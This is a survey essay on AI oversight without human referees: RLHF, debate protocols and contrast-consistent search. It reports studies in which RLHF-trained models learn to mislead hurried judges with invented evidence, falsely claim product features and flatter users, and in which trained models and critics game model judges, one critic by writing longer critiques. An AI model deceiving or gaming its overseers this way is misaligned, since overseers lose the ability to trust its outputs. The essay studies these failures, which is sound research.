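# Whether Removing Human Referees from AI Oversight Removes the Need for Trust or Moves It

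## What a human referee does and what it means to remove one

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, both during training and after release, and correcting the system when its output is wrong. It depends on a referee, the person or system that decides which output is correct or better. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, the referee has typically been a person who reads two answers and picks one. Researchers have proposed a number of referee-free schemes, which are oversight methods in which no human judges individual outputs. Some look for contradictions among a model's answers, or score several models by how well they agree. Others leave the decision to a market or to a program that checks proofs. The dispute is over whether these schemes require less trust than a human judge does, or require just as much but place it where it is harder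 to see.

### How human judgement enters training

Developers start from a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict text. It can continue a medical article or a conspiracy theory equally fluently, so developers have to steer it, usually with labels. A label is an answer recorded for an example, such as "true" for a claim, or "A" for a pair of replies when reply A is better. A correct label is called ground truth, but raters can be wrong, so their labels are only evidence of ground truth, and sometimes poor evidence.

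Raters can score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5, or compare answers with each other. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers mostly train on comparisons. The approach works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The resulting preference label is relative, so when both answers are wrong, it records only which was less wrong. Raters follow written instructions that the developer and the company supplying the raters agree on beforehand. These are often long documents full of priorities and corner cases. A contract at the smaller end costs about half a million dollars.

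Nobody can rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective because the raters' judgement shapes the finished system only through the reward model's predictions. Developers now generate some of their preference labels with AI, but *Reinforcement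 Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

People also judge outputs outside training, as when a programmer reviews an agent's code. A more ambitious proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge who may know less than either picks a winner. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, so for now the fair comparison for a referee-free scheme is the ordinary rater or reviewer.

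### Why developers want to replace the judge

A more serious reason than expense is that reviewers miss things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with basic to advanced Python skills a series of short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first results, so detection can improve. But they remained about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

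That would be a problem even if the errors were accidental. Training on approval can make it worse, because an answer that persuades a rater earns the same reward as a correct one. The most direct measurement comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which is a few years old and used small models. Paid judges evaluated a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, judges accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. The equivalent figure for programming rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had hardly become more accurate at either task, but they had become better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and at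 writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

Two details limit what one can conclude from this. In the programming half, the training reward was for passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for human ratings, although it matched real judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched each other's. And the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of people working without a time limit. The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can persuade hurried judges of wrong answers when people with more time could still find the right ones. It doesn't address the harder case, where more time would not help.

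More recent work finds the same drift. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When an assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, it made the false claim 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers suggested that its claims now depended less on the facts, although its ability to identify those facts had not become much worse. Much of the appeal of referee-free schemes is that, if the accurate answer is still in the model, there may be a way to extract it without asking a rater.

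The mechanism has a fairly clean mathematical description. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and ask when training will make a model more likely to agree. For an idealised version of RLHF they prove that

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(βr)) / Z

where β is how hard training pushes towards high reward, Z is a positive constant for each prompt, and Cov is the covariance, taken over the answers the model would have given before training. Agreement rises exactly when agreeable answers already tend to earn higher reward. To see how often that happens, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then selected the highest-scoring of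 several answers, agreement with the false belief went up on those prompts and down on the rest. So optimising for human approval is not harmful everywhere. It magnifies whatever tilt the raters passed on, and on most of these prompts the tilt favoured the truth.

When raters are biased in the wrong direction, hiring more of the same kind will not fix the problem, because they share the bias. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this worry to research done by AI systems in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some research questions have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The researchers argue that if developers train on human approval for these questions, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

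### The four jobs of a referee

A human referee does at least four jobs, although the phrase "removing the human" suggests only one. Someone has to define the question, for instance whether raters are comparing answers for accuracy or for friendliness. Someone has to set the standard by deciding what counts as accurate or friendly. Someone has to judge each output, which is the job people usually have in mind. And someone has to notice when something has gone wrong, such as instructions that miss an important case or verdicts that have drifted from the standard.

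Different people often hold these jobs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company's published standard discouraged such behaviour, but the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which in effect measured whether users liked a response. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead on the strength of the other results. It began withdrawing the update within days. The launch involved plenty of human judgement, but the testers who noticed the problem had no power to stop it.

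A person can also notice an error without changing their own judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's output on teaching videos and had experts review it. The experts caught 44% of the errors but revised their own ratings in only 21% of instances where the AI's output was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right.

A scheme can take over one of these jobs and leave the rest with people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model produce its own preference labels, which they then used to train a chat assistant. (Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate answers from a model without using any correct labels.) The model gave all the verdicts, and no person compared any two answers. But people still set the question. They wrote the claim that the model was labelling, that one output "is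 more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another, and the rule that A cannot beat B while B beats A. The standard came from people only indirectly, because nobody defined "helpful" and the method relied on the model having learned a suitable meaning from human writing.

In another test, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. The task was designed to be impossible, but real standards can be peculiar too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) argues that judging whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions still needs human grounding, especially in unfamiliar situations. Noticing failures is also hard to hand over. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava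 and colleagues (2026) needed ground-truth labels to measure how such methods fail, and they point out that nobody would have these labels for tasks beyond human ability.

### What a scheme can use instead of a verdict

Without a human rater, a scheme has to get its signal from the models themselves or from events in the world. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can ask it whether a claim is true and read off the probability of "yes". They generally work with the logarithm of that probability, called the log probability, which is zero for certainty and becomes more negative as an answer becomes less likely. A probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. Logarithms are convenient because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of successive answers, so the score for a long list of labels is a sum.

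Activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, are another source. Some patterns among them differ between true and false statements. Contrast-consistent search, for example, searches them for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. Other schemes need only the models' reports. Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps predict other participants' reports.

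Each of these methods starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities or preferences among answers that it brings to a task before it sees any labels. In the poem test, the model had a prior about what makes a poem good, and the sun was not part of it. A rater also has a prior, but we can ask the rater about it.

### Comparing what has to be trusted

A trust assumption is a condition that a scheme does not check but that must hold for its verdicts to be reliable. A trusted party is a person, institution, program or model whose failure would make the verdicts wrong without the scheme detecting it. Human labelling has many of both, including the assumption that a label records a stable judgement. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption on 50 raters. After a rater had chosen between two AI answers, the next page sometimes presented the rejected answer as the rater's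 choice and asked for reasons. Raters did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. Real labelling platforms do not swap answers, so this is not an error rate for labels, but it suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on those choices.

To compare an assumption like this with whatever replaces it, we can first ask whether the new assumption is weaker, meaning that it requires less to be true. "This person can check one step of a proof" is weaker than "this person can check the whole proof in one reading". Often neither assumption implies the other, and then we can only argue about which is more likely to hold. We can also ask whether anyone can check the assumption. A developer can compare hurried raters with patient experts, as long as the experts can find the answer. Finally, we can ask who controls it. In human labelling, each rater controls very little, and the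 developer who writes the instructions controls a great deal.

The last question is whether the assumption fails silently, producing wrong verdicts with no sign of error to the people relying on them. Human labels do badly on this test. When Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels deliberately reversed, reversing 10% lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 points. The margin between better and worse answers had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong in a small model and 33% in a larger one, but the small model's accuracy was still above 61% at 30%. Statistical tests can catch the damage, but they require training several models or having a clean one for comparison. The AI judges Wu tested had the same problem, so replacing human raters with them swaps one assumption for another. Nine of the fifteen judges almost always objected when calmly told that they had picked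 the other answer, but under explicit social pressure the typical judge gave up its choice about nine times in ten.

On one view, removing a human referee only ever moves trust elsewhere. Suppose a model labels claims true or false, and a test checks only that a claim and its negation never get the same label. The model would still pass if every label were reversed, so something outside the test has to determine which labelling is correct. Trust moves to whatever does this, and it may get less scrutiny than a human rater would have.

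The rival view accepts the example and holds that trust can still shrink. If further tests tie the claims together so tightly that only those two labellings survive, one reliable label settles the other ninety-nine. A person who can be trusted once is easier to find than a person who can be trusted a hundred times. Much then depends on how tight such ties are in real tasks, and on who vouches for them. The places where trust could be hiding are these:

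- the author of the consistency tests, which check that answers fit a stated logical or probabilistic relation
- the prior against which a scheme measures coherence, or how well a set of answers fit together
- salience, or how prominent a feature is inside a model and so how likely an unlabelled search is to find it
- the choice of model families, groups of models that share a developer, architecture or training data and so may share errors
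- the resolution source, which declares the outcome that finally scores a prediction or an answer

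## Debate with a weaker or rarely consulted judge

Debate keeps a judge but is meant to make the judge's job much smaller, so it is a good first test of whether oversight can require less trust.

### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge picks the model that gave the most useful true information. One model's win is the other's loss, and the models improve by playing each other repeatedly.

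In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because either debater would have used a better argument if they had one. The one line of argument the judge sees is therefore evidence about all the others.

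This reasoning depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, honesty should win at equilibrium, the point where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question. Their proof covers an idealised game in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play perfectly, the debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go.

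Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. She must also state how many of them fall in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 100 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and finding out could take as long as counting the primes.

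### Asking a person about a single step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a game that an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out all the work that leads to her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
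3. The judge reads only that step and those lines. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

An argument for a wrong answer must contain a wrong step, and Bob can find it by redoing the work, which takes him about as much effort as it took Alice. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is. The theorem assumes that Alice can write an argument that a sufficiently patient person could check from beginning to end, and that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step.

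People don't always agree, so another version has Alice attach a probability to each judgement. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might estimate a 75% chance that a reader would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem for this version also requires that a small shift in the probabilities of the human answers change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and not with the length of the work, but the constants in the proof are so large that, even with K = 1, they come to roughly 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step.

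There is also no human judge after training ends. The models still debate each new question, but the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The developer must therefore trust Bob, and the only reason to do so is the judge's work during training.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debates like the prime-counting one avoid the work of writing out every step by expanding only the part in dispute, but they also let a dishonest debater hide an error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong. Alice then splits the candidates for the smaller factor into five ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which means factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This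 is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, get around the problem by letting Bob be unsure. Alice, the prover, breaks down the claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

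1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives a set of answers, which imply an answer to the claim above. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
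5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on it with larger rewards. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each range a 20% chance. Alice's overall claim is then certainly false, even though Bob hasn't found the flaw. She can challenge him on one range, but she will probably choose one without a factor, where his estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she uses the same tactic again inside that range, the error falls to about 4 points. She gains very little by hiding the flaw from Bob if she can't find it either.

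To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she uses, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, ρ is 100. The protocol therefore suits claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence and does badly on long chains of deduction.

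When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even if it is true. This is a sensible way to fail, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can still do well on average against a dishonest Alice in such cases. But the computation Bob needs can grow as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Readers also had to trust the proof, and an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it. The main theorem of doubly-efficient debate has stronger backing because its creators also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

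*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates the argument's fragility, ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process until a person judges the last subclaim. Bob does not need to know where the lie is. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each run has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch her 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements.

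This is an improvement because honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question rather than an average. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the checking needed for a given way of splitting up a question. If a protocol can only ask for human judgements, without any access to how people make them, finding the flaw takes at least on the order of ρ^d judgements, counting both Bob's predictions and the judge's answers.

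### Experiments with model judges

The theorems assume the judge answers correctly, so only experiments can show how debate works when judges make mistakes. Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could see a story that the human judges could not. Judges reached 84% accuracy with two human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser, but 78% with two AI debaters and 80% with a single AI adviser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models as judges and included tasks with no hidden text. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

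More recent work explains some of this inconsistency. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three pairs and made no difference on the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.)

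Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. One of the judges that didn't benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, so it had started accepting the critic's claims without checking them. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Judges in the successful pairs did check, but they ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. Their verdicts were about as reliable as the critic, so much of the trust had moved there.

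Judging finished answers is easier than judging a model that is being trained to win the judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic didn't fall away after the peak, which matters because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

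But this took some human intervention, because even with a model as the judge, people had to notice that something had gone wrong. In early runs the critic learned that the judge favored longer critiques, and it won almost every debate by writing more. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debaters trained this way would probably learn to fool the judge by default.

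It isn't clear that model judges can stand in for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve after they talked to a single adviser. Even after the debate, they chose the wrong one of two statements more than four times in ten. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models had less room to improve than the people did, but most other settings with model judges also showed no comparable gain.

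### Debate without a judge

We could also remove the judge and let the debaters revise their answers in response to each other until they settle. Suppose one copy of a model answers whether bats are blind, another answers whether bats find their way by sound alone, and each repeatedly revises its answer after reading the other's. The answers fit together well if both are yes or both are no. Over many rounds, the pair will spend most of its time on whichever of these combinations is more probable under the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that this process is a way of maximising coherence. If the model has absorbed the popular myth about bats, the more probable combination could be two yeses, which are both false.

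This process adds no new information about bats. The debaters can correct a stray answer that fits badly with the model's other answers, but not a false one that fits well. Their final agreement looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the error. Even a weak judge helps if the judge knows something that the debaters did not get from each other.

### What a small judge must still get right

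A judge who reads only one step of an argument must be reliable on every step the debaters might pick, because they choose which one the judge reads. Someone who misreads one step in a thousand would do very well in a random audit. But if the errors are independent, an argument with 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one that this person would misread, and a dishonest debater will look for it. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" (2023) leaves open whether its guarantees can hold when the judge is wrong about some steps.

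The judge must also not favour one side for reasons unrelated to the truth. Some biases are easy to test for. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the order in which the debaters spoke, which a developer can detect by swapping the order, without knowing the right answer. It is harder to detect that a judge finds certain false claims more convincing than the truth. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical model judges discuss a debate, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models. Pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes. If the debaters share the judge's blind spot, they may not point out the flaw at all.

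Finally, someone has to accept the way the question was split up. In the protocol from Li and colleagues, all parties agree in advance on a rule for combining the subclaims, and people must be able to verify that correct subclaims lead to a correct conclusion. One of their example rules accepts a claim if most of the correct published papers support it. Suppose journals in some field rarely publish negative results. Alice could then describe every paper honestly, Bob could challenge her as well as anyone could, the judge could read each paper correctly, and the conclusion could still be false. Bob cannot object, because the rule is not up for debate. Whoever wrote the rule has much the same power as the person who writes the instructions for human raters.

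## Contrast-consistent search and what its loss can identify

Unlike debate, contrast-consistent search (CCS) has no judge and no argument to read. It looks for answers in a model's activations, guided only by the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model trained on human approval may learn to write falsehoods that raters can't detect, even while its activations still separate true from false. If CCS worked as hoped, nobody would need to know any of the right answers, and we would only have to trust that rule, which few people would dispute.

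### From a question to a probe

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions without labels, such as "Are cats mammals?", and has five steps:

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts are a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, but nobody records which.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the end of each text, from one chosen layer of the network. Each text becomes a list of numbers, often thousands of them.
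3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Set up a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that the text is true. The weights are the same for every question.
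5. Adjust the weights to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible on average. The language model itself doesn't change.

Let p be the probe's number for the "Yes" text and q its number for the "No" text. The loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p − (1 − q))²

confidence loss = min(p, q)²

The consistency loss is zero when p and q add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises that solution by being small only when p or q is close to zero. After training, the method averages p and 1 − q to get the probability of "yes", and answers "yes" if this is above 0.5.

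"Probability" is a slightly loose term here. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) used an extended version of CCS to examine how 16 models represent harmful and harmless statements. They point out that the scores of contradictory statements need not add up to one, so the scores are better read as relative strengths.

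### The original argument and results

Burns and colleagues argued that truth has a structure that few other features in a model are likely to share. When the answer to a question changes from "Yes" to "No", the topic stays the same, but the truth of the text has to flip. A direction in the activations along which the value reliably flips is therefore a good candidate for truth.

They tested six models, all very old by now, on ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, which suggests it had found something more general than a quirk of the reviews.

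The most suggestive experiment put a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were hardly affected. The strange format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop, since Burns and colleagues found similar effects when the preceding answers were correct. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model still "knew" the answers when its output was wrong.

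Even on the most favourable reading, using CCS means trusting that the model can determine whether a text is true and that it does so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

### Why the loss can't single out truth

Here is the loss for a few possible outputs on "Are cats mammals?":

| p ("Yes" text) | q ("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
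|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |

The contrast-consistent search loss penalizes contradictory and undecided outputs, but reversing every answer does not change the loss, so it cannot be used to tell which set of answers is right.

The ambiguity is much larger than this one reversal. Swapping p and q on any single question leaves the total loss unchanged, so n questions have 2^n labellings with the same loss. That is eight labellings for three questions and about 10^30 for 100. Using the loss alone, one reliable label settles only its own question, because each term of the loss involves only one question.

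Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this problem into two theorems. The first says that for any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe achieves the lowest possible loss and answers according to h. The rule could be "1 if the question has an even number of letters". The proof sets p = h and q = 1 − h:

- The consistency loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.
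- Either h or 1 − h is zero, so the confidence loss is also 0.
- The final prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h.

The total can't be negative, so zero is optimal. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its loss can only approach zero.

The second theorem covers probes with intermediate values. For any probe and any list of desired answers, we can construct a new probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. The new probe matches the old one wherever the old one already gives the desired answer, and elsewhere it replaces p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q.

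This theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q)², because the original rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, so the answer is "yes". Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, while the corrected one would stay at 0.01. The original formula has the same problem, since swapping p and q reverses the answer without changing the loss.

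The theorems therefore show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth but, as Farquhar and colleagues say, they do not show that training will find an arbitrary probe, or even that a linear probe can represent one. To answer by counting letters, a probe would have to score the "Yes" text highly for questions with an even number of letters and the "No" text highly for the rest. A linear probe can do this across many questions only if the model's activations encode that combination of letter count and final word. So a linear probe probably cannot represent most of the 2^n labellings, at least when there are many questions. But when there are fewer texts than activations, which is common in this kind of work, it can fit almost any labelling of its training questions.

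A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and say that the model narrows down the possibilities even though the loss does not. Burns has argued that only a few truth-like features would remain, and that someone could then list them and identify the right one, which would take far fewer labels than marking every answer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy negation consistency as well as the truth does. They also planted distracting features in prompts and found that CCS can learn something other than truth in practice.

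### What does most of the work

The contrast pairs, rather than the loss, seem to explain much of why CCS often gets good results. Burns and colleagues also subtracted one set of activations in each pair from the other and used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This method doesn't use the CCS loss, but its accuracy averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out how small the gap was, and they found largely the same in their own experiments. They also cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy, so CCS had not found a unique "truth" classifier.

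It would be going too far to say that consistency is irrelevant. Let s and t be the scores of the two texts along some direction, each averaging zero after normalisation. Then:

average of (s − t)² = average of s² + average of t² − 2 × average of st

The variance that PCA maximises is largest when the scores in a pair are extreme and have opposite signs, so PCA also favours something like confidence and consistency. The result shows that the contrast-consistent search loss adds little once we have the pairs, but not that the opposition between "Yes" and "No" adds little.

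In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the loss in turn, using five datasets on which CCS does well. Accuracy was 87–100% with both terms, 81–100% with only the confidence loss, and 60–70% with only the consistency loss. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the original argument, since negation consistency was supposed to distinguish truth.

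Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve in a direction where the activations barely vary. Every score is then close to 0.5, so any two add up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions where the activations vary a lot. On these datasets, the difference between true and false texts is often one of the largest sources of variation, so the probe tends to find it. The logic of negation doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on the model and the data.

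The method fails on the COPA dataset, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. After "The host served dinner to his guests", one option is that the guests went hungry and another is that they were gracious. These options differ in gloominess as well as plausibility. If "choice 1" is the gloomier answer, then "choice 2" is not, so gloominess passes the negation test just as truth does. Schouten and Bloem found that the leading direction tracked this difference in sentiment. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

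These directions came from a new version of the method, which looks for variation that reverses within pairs, measured relative to the overall variation. It has an exact solution and ranks the directions by strength. Ordinary CCS instead starts from random weights, and on one dataset its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the start. The ranking can also be used to spot ambiguity without labels, because when several directions have similar strength, the pairs probably differ in more than one way. But a single strong direction could still be the wrong one, and on COPA people had to read the examples to recognise sentiment.

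### The choices people still make

Someone has to choose which of the model's activations CCS uses. When Burns and colleagues repeated the absurd-answers test on UnifiedQA with activations from the decoder, which produces the output, instead of the encoder, which processes the input, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Its apparent robustness in the original test came from using the encoder. Burns and colleagues generally chose between the two by comparing the loss, which needs no labels, but others have used labels. Canavan and colleagues picked the layer where CCS did best on a set of maths problems, and Wen and colleagues, who compared CCS with their own method, reported its best accuracy over all layers. Choosing the layer this way is generous to CCS as a benchmark, but a developer without the answers couldn't do it.

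The wording of the prompt matters too. On questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues improved one model's accuracy by adding an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. They found that this prompt was better by checking the answers, though it looks sensible in hindsight.

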